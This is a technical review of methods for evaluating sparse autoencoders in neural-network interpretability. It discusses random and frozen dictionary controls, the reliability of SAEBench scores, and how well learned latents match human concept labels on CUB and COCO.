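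In one version of the data, all concepts were equally common. BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders explained 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 concepts, and a Matryoshka autoencoder also recovered almost none. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to find the concepts. BatchTopK differs from TopK mainly in sharing its limit on active latents across a batch, so the failures seem to come from how particular designs train rather than from sparse dictionaries in general.

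In the other version, the most common concepts appeared in about 6% of inputs and the rarest in about three in a million. This is closer to real networks, where a few concepts are common and most are rare. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts. The other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common, but still explained about 71% of the variance. This is possible because the most common 9% of concepts account for about 60% of all occurrences, so an autoencoder can reconstruct most of an average input while missing most of the concepts.

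Korznikov and colleagues made the concepts in their test independent of each other, unlike real concepts, so they repeated it on SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data with hierarchies and correlations. TopK again matched the true concepts most closely. With 100 active latents, the average similarity between a true concept and its nearest latent was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own test, Matryoshka had been best at detecting when concepts were present, which is a different measure from how closely latents match the concepts' directions.

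### Three partly random dictionaries

For real networks, Korznikov and colleagues used controls instead of known concepts. They trained autoencoders on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, with 73,728 and 131,072 latents respectively. For each design, they also trained three restricted versions on the same data:

- A frozen decoder has random dictionary directions that never change. Training adjusts only the encoder.
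- A soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, but each can move until its cosine similarity with its starting direction falls to 0.8.
- A frozen encoder reads the activations through random weights that never change. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They compared the dictionaries on reconstruction, descriptions and two further tests. Sparse probing tests whether one latent or a handful captures a concept that people have labelled, such as a text's language, its topic or the profession of the person it describes. For each concept, the test picks the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the label. It then trains a simple classifier on that latent alone and measures its accuracy on new texts. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

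Causal editing tests whether changing latents changes one fact without disturbing others. For example, the test encodes the word "Paris", replaces some of its latent values with those for "Tokyo", and decodes the result back into the language model. Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same. Training determines which latents to replace, so the test involves some learning even when the dictionary is random.

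The table shows the BatchTopK results for the earlier Gemma layer, with about 160 active latents per input. Each figure is an average over three random seeds.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
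| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Descriptions of the fully trained dictionary's latents scored 0.90 on average, compared with 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder. The frozen encoder did much worse, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. Some of its best latents still had sensible descriptions.

Korznikov and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the controls match trained autoencoders on descriptions, probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But no single control matched the trained autoencoder on everything. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, which was far behind on editing, and the editing figure comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which was far behind on probing.

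Across the models, layers and designs, the trained dictionaries also had a statistically significant advantage in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Some of the remaining comparisons may have been too small to detect a difference, because they used only three seeds per dictionary.

The editing scores on Llama and the later Gemma layer are nearly useless as evidence either way. Fully trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and one frozen-decoder version on Llama scored 0.485 even though it reconstructed nothing and had a probing accuracy of exactly 0.50. It could score that high because part of the editing score measures whether other facts stay the same, and an edit that changes nothing gets a perfect score on that part.

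### How random are the controls?

The soft-frozen decoder does best of the three on reconstruction and editing, but it is also the least random. Let r be a latent's starting direction and u any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. Training can move the latent to

0.8r + 0.6u,

which has length 1 and a cosine similarity of exactly 0.8 with r. The direction u is entirely free, so training can point it at a concept. The latent then has a similarity of 0.6 with that concept. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with any given concept, and even the best of 73,728 random directions reaches only about 0.09. A latent with a similarity of 0.6 has therefore learned a great deal.

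The chance that a given concept direction has a similarity of at least 0.8 to any latent's starting direction is less than one in 10³¹⁵. Korznikov and colleagues defend this control on the grounds that the latents therefore almost certainly can't line up exactly with real concepts. They are correct, but a latent can respond to a concept and help to rebuild it without pointing exactly along it. When the researchers required a similarity of 0.95 to the starting directions, the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. The problem remains under this tighter limit, because the coefficient of u can still be 0.31, more than three times the best random similarity.

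They included this control because ordinary training seems to change the directions surprisingly little. In one JumpReLU run, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most directions were still close to where they started, and it ended at 0.86. They call this lazy training. It suggests that an autoencoder can get most of its reconstruction from small adjustments to random directions, though small adjustments to tens of thousands of latents can add up to a lot of information.

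The fully frozen controls are cleaner, and they reconstruct much less accurately. For JumpReLU, explained variance was 0.58 with a frozen decoder and 0.60 with a frozen encoder, compared with 0.85 for the trained version. But half of each control still learns, so the encoder paired with a frozen decoder can learn to activate a latent for French text even if the latent's dictionary direction is unrelated to French. In the version shown in the table, Korznikov and colleagues also drew the frozen decoder's directions to vary in the same way as the network's real activations, so they were not completely arbitrary. With directions drawn uniformly, explained variance was only 0.43.

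In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) created a control by replacing all the weights of a public autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, which has 16,384 latents, with random ones. Chanin adjusted only a single threshold, to keep the average number of active latents the same. In another control, Chanin kept the trained encoder but shuffled the decoder, so that each latent added another latent's direction to the reconstruction.

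Both versions were evaluated on six tests from SAEBench, the standard benchmark collection for sparse autoencoders. Two are forms of sparse probing. One of these, sae-probes, normally uses 113 datasets instead of five. Two others remove latents and measure the effect on a classifier. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two things, such as profession and gender, and tests whether removing the latents most associated with gender corrects it. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether removing the latents that matter most for one profession leaves the classifiers for other professions unaffected.

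| Benchmark | Trained | Decoder shuffled | Entirely random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Descriptions | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The entirely random dictionary scored lower than the trained one on all six tests. For targeted probe perturbation, though, the difference is not convincing, because the trained dictionary's score varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.029). So training produces something these tests can detect.

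Shuffling the decoder had no effect on probing or descriptions because both tests depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder alone determines. This helps explain why Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoder did so well on probing. A high score on either test is evidence about what activates a latent, but not about what it adds to the reconstruction. The frozen encoder is therefore the more informative control on these two tests. It did worse than the frozen decoder on probing and worse than the trained dictionary on both.

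Two papers that used sparse autoencoders for practical tasks compared trained dictionaries with random ones. *SAE-Audit* (2026) presents a way of checking predictions about clinical trials, which scored clearly lower with random directions than with trained latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used latents to find matching items, such as statements in formal mathematics. Its trained dictionary beat a random one with 131,072 latents in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. However, the random dictionary was at a disadvantage because it used one threshold for all its latents, while the trained one had a separate threshold for each. In addition, 11% of the random latents were never active on the sample used to set the random dictionary's threshold.

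### How a random latent can match a concept

An entirely random dictionary still did far better than guessing. On sparse probing with five latents, it scored 0.744, compared with 0.50 for guessing. This improvement over guessing was about two-thirds as large as the trained dictionary's.

Random latents can do well on this test because it uses the best of thousands. Suppose the activations for French and English text differ by ten standard deviations along one direction, and vary equally in all directions otherwise. A latent aligned exactly with that direction separates the two languages almost perfectly. A typical random latent in 2,304 dimensions has a cosine similarity of 0.02 with that direction, so the languages differ by only 0.2 standard deviations along it, and the best threshold classifies 54% of texts correctly. But the best of 73,728 random latents has a similarity of about 0.09,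 which gives a difference of 0.9 standard deviations and an accuracy of 67%.

This latent does well because its random weights happen to suit the task, not because of which texts were chosen. It will do just as well on new texts, so testing on unseen data doesn't reveal that the match is due to chance. A larger dictionary makes such matches more likely, and combining five latents increases the accuracy further. Chance matches also occur in trained dictionaries, so an analyst who finds a latent that predicts "French" 67% of the time can't conclude that the network or the autoencoder has a concept of French.

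Korznikov and colleagues draw much the same conclusion. In the abstract of their paper's first version, they concluded that current sparse autoencoders "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, they instead conclude that the current scores are not enough to certify that the features are meaningful. In the revised paper, they also describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

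The softer conclusion fits the evidence better, and it also weakens one of the paper's inferences. The paper suggests that TopK's success on artificial data does not carry over to real networks, because partly random TopK dictionaries did about as well as trained ones on Gemma. But if these scores can't show whether a dictionary has found the right directions, they can't show that TopK has failed to find them.

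They recommend that anyone proposing a new kind of autoencoder train all three controls alongside it, preferably with several seeds, and report the difference on each score separately. In a small comparison on CLIP, they looked at the images that activated trained and random latents. Some trained latents in two of the four layers showed clearer concepts, but many in the other two were ambiguous, so the difference was not always obvious. They did not measure this difference, so the control remains much less developed for images than for text.

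### Dictionaries trained on untrained networks

Another control randomises the network instead of the autoencoder. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained autoencoders on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and on the models as they were before training. A random network has learned nothing about language, so any concept in its dictionary must come from the text, the network's structure or the autoencoder.

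When automatic descriptions of 100 latents from each autoencoder were scored, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped for the larger models. Scores were near chance only for an extra control, in which a trained network received fresh random noise in place of every word. Reconstruction quality was also often similar for trained and random networks.

A random network can produce such results because it still treats the same word in the same way each time. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a single layer. If the input is a sparse combination of concepts, x = Dz, then multiplying it by random weights W gives

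Wx = (WD)z.

A random layer W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the code z the same. An autoencoder can recover a latent for the word "file" from a random layer because the concept was already in the input. Heap and colleagues also found that passing word vectors through a small random network made them easier to reconstruct with a sparse code. Random layers may therefore add some sparse structure as well as preserve it, and Heap and colleagues don't settle which effect matters more.

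The latents from trained networks were more sophisticated, though. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In random networks it stayed low, and many latents responded to only one or a few words. A latent described as "activates on the word *file*" can score as well as one described as "activates on descriptions of regret", because the description score measures only how well a description predicts the latent's activity.

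Most replies in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, took this as a problem with the score. One commenter pointed out that latents for single words are the easiest to describe, and that all three examples from random networks in the paper's appendix were single-word latents. The commenter added that a random network should not produce, for example, a latent that responds to a word's position in the text.

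Researchers at Anthropic had already tried this control in 2023, on a one-layer network with random weights. Many of the latents they found responded to single words. The others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not interpret them. Description scores did separate trained from random networks in that study. Heap and colleagues saw a similar gap for their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. They also cite work on chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

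Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average description score doesn't show that autoencoders find something extra in trained networks, and they leave open whether autoencoders do. Their result matters for explanations because finding a latent for "file" is no evidence that the network learned the concept, since the latent would be there without any training. The latent still isn't spurious, because people recognise it and it depends on the evidence its name implies.

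One commenter in the discussion suggested also comparing the autoencoder with a linear classifier on the network's activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether autoencoders could beat such baselines. According to Chanin, classifiers that used a few latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression when data were scarce, when labels contained errors and when the test texts differed from the training texts. An autoencoder can do worse in this comparison and still have learned real concepts, because logistic regression has the labels from the start and can use every neuron.

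### Are the benchmarks reliable?

Even with a good control, a score has to be stable enough to show a difference. Chanin ran each SAEBench test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the test's random seed, and calculated how much two autoencoders' scores must differ for a single run of each to distinguish them. The figures below are for a Gemma-2-2B autoencoder with 65,000 latents.

| Benchmark | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
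|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing (combined score) | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

By this standard, the 0.03 difference in one-latent probing between Korznikov and colleagues' trained dictionary and their frozen decoder is too small to interpret from single runs. They averaged three training runs, which helps, but the scores of their trained dictionaries also varied by about 0.03 between seeds. The trained dictionary and the frozen decoder therefore appear to match partly because the score is imprecise. For targeted probe perturbation, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself.

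A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also tracked the scores during training. When the tests removed 500 latents, the scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both fell as training continued. If these scores measured quality, that would mean the autoencoders got worse with training. When the tests removed the usual ten latents, the score for spurious correlation removal fell for two of the four autoencoders.

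SynthSAEBench allowed a more direct check, because Chanin could compare the scores of 35 trained autoencoders with how closely their directions matched the true concepts. Sparse probing scores agreed fairly well with how close the match was. For concepts that combined several artificial ones, the rank correlation ranged from 0.55 to 0.82, depending on how many latents the classifier could use. But the test can become too easy to separate good autoencoders from worse ones. With 16 latents, nearly every autoencoder detected single concepts with more than 99% accuracy, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

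Scores from targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of −0.03 with the dictionaries' true quality at the test's usual setting. For spurious correlation removal, the correlation was 0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500, meaning that better dictionaries tended to get worse scores at 500. Even with ten latents, the test ranked 11 of the trained autoencoders above a perfect dictionary that Chanin had built from the true concepts. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

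The remaining benchmarks can distinguish very different autoencoders but are less reliable for similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder, each from three seeds. Only seven of 34 scores differed clearly between the variants. Four of these measured reconstruction, and the other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five, and the combined score for causal editing. On several of the remaining scores, including one-latent sparse probing, each seed gave a different winner. Published improvements are usually about the size of the differences between these variants, so a new design could score higher because of its seed.

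Chanin attributes the reliability of sae-probes to its many datasets and more careful classifier training, and suggests using both in the other tests. Artificial data can't show whether the description and editing scores are valid, because descriptions need real text and edits need a real language model. There is evidence that these two scores are repeatable and fall when the dictionary is random, but no direct check that a higher score means the dictionary is closer to the network's own concepts.

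## Do learned concepts match human categories?

When people have already labelled images with concepts, researchers can compare latents with those labels instead of relying on a language model's descriptions. The labels predate the autoencoder, so nobody can tailor them to its latents.

### Precision, recall and F1

The simplest comparison treats a latent as a detector that is on when its value is above zero and otherwise off. Precision is the share of the images activating the latent that have the label. Recall is the share of the labelled images that activate it. F1 combines the two:

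F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 images have the label "striped breast", and two latents, A and B, are active for different images.

| Active latent | Labelled images | Other images | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| B | 40 | 5 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| A or B | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The dictionary scores only 0.65 when judged by its best single latent, but 0.90 when an image counts as striped if either latent A or latent B is active. If A responds to fine streaks and B to broad bars, the lower score understates the alignment, because training has split one human concept into two latents.

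But the same numbers could come from a latent A for song sparrows and a latent B for savannah sparrows, two species with striped breasts. Neither latent would respond to stripes themselves, so 0.90 would overstate the alignment. With enough narrow latents, a group can reproduce any set of images. For example, a dictionary with a separate latent for every image could perfectly match an arbitrary category such as "photographed on a Tuesday". A group could also match a category by chance, since 4,096 latents can form over 11 billion groups of three.

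### Several latents for one label

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, developed a search for groups of latents that together match a label, and applied it to CUB's full set of bird attributes and the 80 object categories in COCO. The search first picks the latent that best matches the images with the label. It then sets aside the labelled images that this latent covers and picks the latent that best matches the rest. It repeats this step until another latent would no longer raise F1 or the group reaches a fixed limit, normally three latents.

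In the example, the search picks A first, which leaves 50 labelled images uncovered. B covers 40 of these, while a near copy of A would cover none. Suppose a third latent is active for the last ten labelled images but also for 30 images without the label. Adding it would raise recall to 1 but cut precision to 0.71, so F1 would fall to 0.83 and the search would stop at two latents. The recommended version weights precision more than recall at each step, because a later latent can cover images that earlier ones missed but can't remove their false alarms.

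Taking the latents with the highest individual F1 works much worse than the step-by-step search. For a Matryoshka autoencoder with 256 latents on COCO, groups of ten chosen this way scored 0.08, while the step-by-step search with a limit of ten scored 0.34. With 2,048 latents, the scores were 0.16 and 0.40. With a limit of 20 on CUB, half of the attributes needed five latents or fewer. A few needed more than ten, which Klotz and colleagues take as a sign that the autoencoder had not really learned those attributes.

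Treating latents as on or off means a weak activation counts as much as a strong one. Klotz and colleagues defend this by arguing that a latent shouldn't get credit for meaning one thing when it is weakly active and another when it is strongly active. They also tried a search that uses activation strength, which did about as well on COCO with small and moderate dictionaries but scored close to zero on CUB.

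To correct for accidental matches, they run the same search on an untrained TopK autoencoder of the same size and subtract its score. The correction matters because the untrained score rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. The COCO scores above include it. It can't fix the sparrow problem, because the autoencoder learns its species latents during training.

### Changing one thing in the picture

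When an image is edited to give a bird stripes, a latent for stripes should activate, but a latent for song sparrows should not. To test this, Klotz and colleagues used the image generator Flux2 to make pairs of images that differ in one attribute. For birds, they gave Flux2 a photo to edit and a second photo showing the new attribute, and told it to keep the bird's identity, pose and background. This produced 2,933 usable pairs covering 43 attributes. For COCO, they only removed objects, because inserting them often made scenes unrealistic, and kept 2,534 pairs.

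They checked every COCO pair by eye, but only the bird pairs that a classifier had flagged as suspicious. In a blind recheck of a sample, they rejected 10.7% of the unflagged bird pairs, so roughly a tenth of the bird pairs that nobody had checked may be faulty.

The response score, called TAPAScore, adds up the changes in the expected direction. Suppose the breast changes from solid to striped in 100 pairs. The latents matched to "striped" switch on in 40 pairs and off in five, for an average change of 0.35. Those matched to "solid" switch off in 30 and on in ten, for an average of −0.20. The score is 0.35 − (−0.20) = 0.55. Latents that respond only to the species would score about zero.

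Klotz and colleagues computed both scores for four types of autoencoder, trained on image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2. For an untrained autoencoder and for random activations, the matching score was clearly lower and the response score fell to nearly zero. Three measures from earlier work were less dependable. The monosemanticity score, which is the average similarity of the images that activate a latent, barely changed. A measure of how well single latents predict attributes showed the difference on COCO but not on CUB. A third, which tests whether similar images still have similar codes, gave the untrained autoencoder a better score than the trained ones.

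Still, all the autoencoders matched the labels much less closely than supervised probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the labels from the same image vectors. The vectors therefore contained information about the attributes that the autoencoders did not isolate in a few latents.

With CLIP, the best dictionary size depended on the type of autoencoder and on which score the researchers used:

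| Type | Matching on CUB | Response on CUB | Response on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Best at 2,048 latents | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls in larger dictionaries |
| BatchTopK | Best at 512 | Follows matching | Falls in larger dictionaries |
| Matryoshka | Best at 256 | Follows matching | Best at 2,048, but lower overall |
| JumpReLU | Best at 4,096 | Roughly level | Falls only at 4,096 |

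On COCO, matching improved with dictionary size for all four types and then levelled off, mostly between 512 and 1,024 latents. Larger dictionaries thus often matched the labels better but responded less well to edits. The sparrow example suggests one reason, which is that as latents become narrower, a group of them can cover the striped birds species by species, and adding stripes to a bird of another species then activates none of them.

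Another possible reason is CUB's small size. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka, larger dictionaries reconstructed CUB test images less accurately, which Klotz and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The decline was also milder with DINOv2, where the Matryoshka autoencoder's response on CUB kept improving up to the largest dictionary size. Their advice to use moderately sized dictionaries may therefore not apply to autoencoders trained on millions of images.

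The matching score is also an unreliable proxy for the response score. Across the CLIP autoencoders, the two scores were positively correlated on the bird pairs, but on the COCO pairs their correlation was close to zero for groups of latents and negative for single latents.

An edit should also leave unrelated latents unchanged. Yet the groups matched to attributes that the edit did not target switched on or off 21% of the time on the bird pairs and 12% on the COCO pairs. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low. The rate for the birds is not negligible, but random switching in both directions would cancel out in the response score, so it can't explain a high score.

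### Building supervised concepts from learned ones

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) compares latents with the directions that a concept bottleneck learns for its labelled concepts, rather than with the labels themselves. The values in a sparse autoencoder's code are usually non-negative, so the decoder can add its dictionary directions but not subtract them. The vectors it can build this way form a cone. If the dictionary contains the human concepts, even split across several directions, the bottleneck's directions should lie inside or close to that cone.

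The main measure, coverage, is the share of the squared length of the bottleneck's directions that the dictionary can reproduce, with a penalty for using many latents. It doesn't require any single latent to point along a concept, because two latents 20 degrees to either side of "striped" can add up to it exactly. The table compares trained TopK autoencoders with untrained ones.

| Network and images | Coverage, trained | Coverage, untrained | R², trained | R², untrained | F1, trained | F1, untrained |
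|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CUB | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, CUB | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The untrained dictionaries covered far more of the human concepts. Rocchi and colleagues explain that random directions spread more widely, which makes their cone larger, and they warn against using coverage alone. The warning also applies to their comparison of designs. They favour ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders partly because these had a coverage of 0.73 on CUB with ResNet-50, compared with 0.25 for TopK, but an untrained TopK autoencoder reached 0.65. Individual latents in the two favoured designs correlated slightly better with the bottleneck's concepts than TopK's did, but their F1 was lower.

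R² is the share of variation in the bottleneck's concept scores that a weighted sum of all the latents can predict. It differed clearly between trained and untrained dictionaries on ImageNet but much less on CUB, where random latents already preserved most of the information.

To compute F1, Rocchi and colleagues took the 20 most active latents for each image, replaced each with the bottleneck concept whose scores it followed most closely, and compared the resulting list with the bottleneck's own top 20. The highest F1 for any trained TopK autoencoder in this comparison was 0.17. R² may be high while F1 is low because the code as a whole contains information about human concepts but spreads it over many latents. If so, an explanation that lists only the few strongest latents would miss most of that information.

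These bottlenecks are an imperfect standard. In their main experiments, Rocchi and colleagues trained the concept and class predictions together, and Koh and colleagues found that concept scores trained this way drifted away from the radiologists' concepts. The 3,545 ImageNet concepts also came from an automatic labelling pipeline rather than from people. Rocchi and colleagues therefore treat a bottleneck as a partial reference, meaning that a good dictionary should contain the bottleneck's concepts but may contain many others.

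### Categories within categories

Human categories are nested. Every rooster is a chicken and every chicken is a bird, so a dictionary that matched human categories would have latents that nest in the same way. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) looked for this nesting in six types of autoencoder with about 6,100 latents each. They trained the autoencoders on image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2 and on activations from Gemma-4 E2B, a multimodal model.

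For five of the types, they inferred the hierarchy from the activations. They linked a general latent to a specific one if the general latent was active in about 90% of the cases where the specific one was, giving stronger activations more weight. They then removed very small families and latents with too many children.

On CLIP, about a third of the latents in an ordinary TopK autoencoder belonged to a hierarchy, and nearly all of these hierarchies had only two levels. A Matryoshka design that reconstructs each input at several levels of sparsity did best. More than half of its latents belonged to a hierarchy, and 1,147 of them were at the third level or deeper. In one family, a general latent for birds had a child for chickens, which had children for roosters, hens and eggs. The bird latent also had a child for angels, probably because of the wings and feathers. Another family grouped swimming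 pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables by the English word "pool" rather than by appearance, presumably because CLIP learned from captions that use the word for all three.

Grandien and colleagues also found a milder form of absorption, in which the general latent stays active but weakens as the specific one strengthens. In an invented example, "tennis racket" might rise from 2 to 5 between two photographs while "tennis" falls from 3 to 1. In a classifier that adds up the latents' contributions, "tennis" would then contribute less in the photograph with the clearer racket. The average correlation between parent (general) and child (specific) latents was positive for every type they measured on CLIP, but each type had many families in which the correlation was negative.

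Imposing a hierarchy during training does not guarantee that the learned categories are meaningful. H-SAE has 361 general latents with 16 children each. Parents and children were consistently active together, but many children did not respond to any recognisable concept.

None of these measures uses human judgement. Grandien and colleagues use the monosemanticity score to decide which of two latents is more specific. In Klotz and colleagues' tests, this score barely distinguished trained from untrained autoencoders. It does track specificity, since when Grandien and colleagues applied it to ImageNet's human-made hierarchy, the child category came out as more specific than its parent for 94% of the links. But a narrow set of similar images can score well without being a category that anyone uses.

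### Conflicts with human concepts

A latent that matches no human concept may still show that the list of human concepts is incomplete. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving farther from the other. Diving into the ocean brings the traveller closer to both, which the traveller can't explain without the concept of depth.

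To detect such cases, the measure compares two human concepts with one latent. Let z be the similarity between the two human concepts, and s₁ and s₂ the latent's similarity to each. The three are "frustrated" if z and the product s₁s₂ have opposite signs. For example, if z is 0.4, s₁ is 0.6 and s₂ is −0.5, the human concepts point in similar directions, but the latent points toward one and away from the other. The product is −0.3, so the strength of the conflict is 0.3. For each pair of human concepts, the measure keeps the latent with the strongest conflict.

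In simulations by Parisini and colleagues, ordinary similarity between directions did not reliably reveal these conflicts. They therefore train a separate classifier on the task and give more weight to the directions that affect its output for inputs near the boundary between classes. With this weighting, the measure was higher in 50 simulations of a round Earth than in 50 of a flat one. In another 600 simulated datasets, concept bottlenecks were less accurate when a hidden concept conflicted with the known ones than when it reinforced them, while an ordinary classifier did about equally well in both cases.

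Parisini and colleagues also tried to tell gulls from terns in CUB photographs. Among these birds, white upperparts tend to occur with a gull-like shape and with a solid wing pattern, but the shape and the wing pattern don't tend to occur together. The conflict between white upperparts and gull-like shape was stronger in a bottleneck trained on only those two attributes than in one that also included wing pattern. A test on sarcastic headlines gave a similar result when emotional intensity was the missing concept.

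This evidence is still thin. Both real-data results had a p-value of 0.0488, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and came from ten overlapping splits of the data. Parisini and colleagues also knew which concept was missing because they had removed it themselves, so they did not show that the method can discover a concept nobody has thought of. A conflict is a reason to look for a missing concept, but it does not prove that one exists. It is not a logical contradiction, since the wing pattern of real gulls and terns has exactly these relationships with the other two attributes.

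### Training latents to match the labels

If ordinary training doesn't produce a latent for each human concept, researchers can use labels to create one. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this for relations between people and facts, such as "birth date" or "university". It reserves one latent, or slot, for each relation and leaves 10,000 or more latents free. The autoencoder first learns to reconstruct activations in the usual way. A second stage adds the labels, because using them from the start made the slots unstable.

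The second stage has three extra loss terms. The first rewards the autoencoder for making the labelled relation's slot the most active. The second penalises correlations between the slots and the free latents, so that information about a relation stays in its slot. The third trains a small classifier to predict the answer from the slots alone.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, which they had trained on questions about 1,000 invented people. Each question asked for one of six facts. They used two wordings of each question for training and two others for testing. To see whether the slots affected the answers, they swapped one relation for another, so that a question about Alice's birth date, for example, would produce her university instead. The swaps worked 94.8% of the time. On a harder task that chained two of 20 relations, such as "the classmate of the mentor of Barbara",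 swaps worked four times as often as with an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

When autoencoders were trained on activations from every layer of GPT-2, each relation mainly activated its own slot in the middle layers, and swaps gave strong control there. The result therefore depended on how the network represented the relation at that layer, as well as on the labels.

The swaps show that the slots affect the model's answers, but not that GPT-2 itself uses one direction for each relation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one mapping comes from the supervision. The third loss term may also cause leakage, because it trains the slots to predict the answer itself. The exact value of the "birth date" slot may therefore carry information about which date is correct, not only that the question concerns a date.

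The method also requires someone to choose the relations and label examples of each, which removes the main advantage of learned concepts. The one-relation task has just one correct slot per question, whereas a bird photograph has many attributes at once. The experiments cover only GPT-2 and up to 20 relations, though Yang and colleagues expect the method to work for other models and other kinds of concept.

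### What a mismatch means

Klotz and colleagues defend human labels as a standard because the labels record what people consistently notice. Labels also let researchers compare thousands of latents without a new user study. An explanation needs words its readers already know, so a latent that matches no human category is hard to use in one, even if it is important to the model.

The argument against requiring learned concepts to match human labels is that every list of labels is incomplete. CUB's attributes describe birds, so a latent that responded precisely to tall grass or a blurred background would match none of them. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of their unmatched latents are of this kind. Requiring a strict match would also exclude concepts that are useful for finding errors, such as the basketball jerseys that Ghorbani and colleagues' method discovered.

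This objection can apply to scores that start from the latents, but not to scores that start from the human attributes. Klotz and colleagues' matching score finds the best latents for each human attribute and averages over the attributes. Extra latents for grass or blur don't lower it, so unlabelled concepts can't explain why the autoencoders scored below the probes. Rocchi and colleagues' F1 starts from the most active latents in each image, so it will be low if many of them represent things outside the bottleneck's list, even if every latent is meaningful.

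CUB's labels are known to be noisy, which can lower either score. But the supervised probes learned from the same labels and still did much better, so noise probably isn't the main reason for the autoencoders' lower scores. The comparison does favour the probes somewhat, because they can learn the annotators' habits, including their consistent mistakes.

The most informative images for judging a single latent are those where its activation doesn't match the label. Suppose a latent is active for 60 photographs, of which 40 have the label "striped breast", giving it a precision of 0.67. New annotators who don't know how the latent responded then examine the other 20 and find stripes in 15 of them. With the labels corrected, the latent's precision is 0.92, so most of the mismatch came from missing labels. Klotz and colleagues found a mild case of this, in which some of the top images for "striped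 breast" showed stripes but lacked the label.

Sometimes a latent represents a real concept, but with different boundaries from the human category. The latents that best matched "orange upperparts" were also highly active for birds with orange underparts, so they seem to represent orange plumage in general. Editing the colour of each body part separately would test this. The top images for the latent that best matched "sports ball" were four tennis scenes, at least one without a visible ball. If this latent stays active after an editor removes the ball from a tennis photograph, it responds to tennis, and the explanation "because of a ball" would be wrong even though tennis is a good concept.

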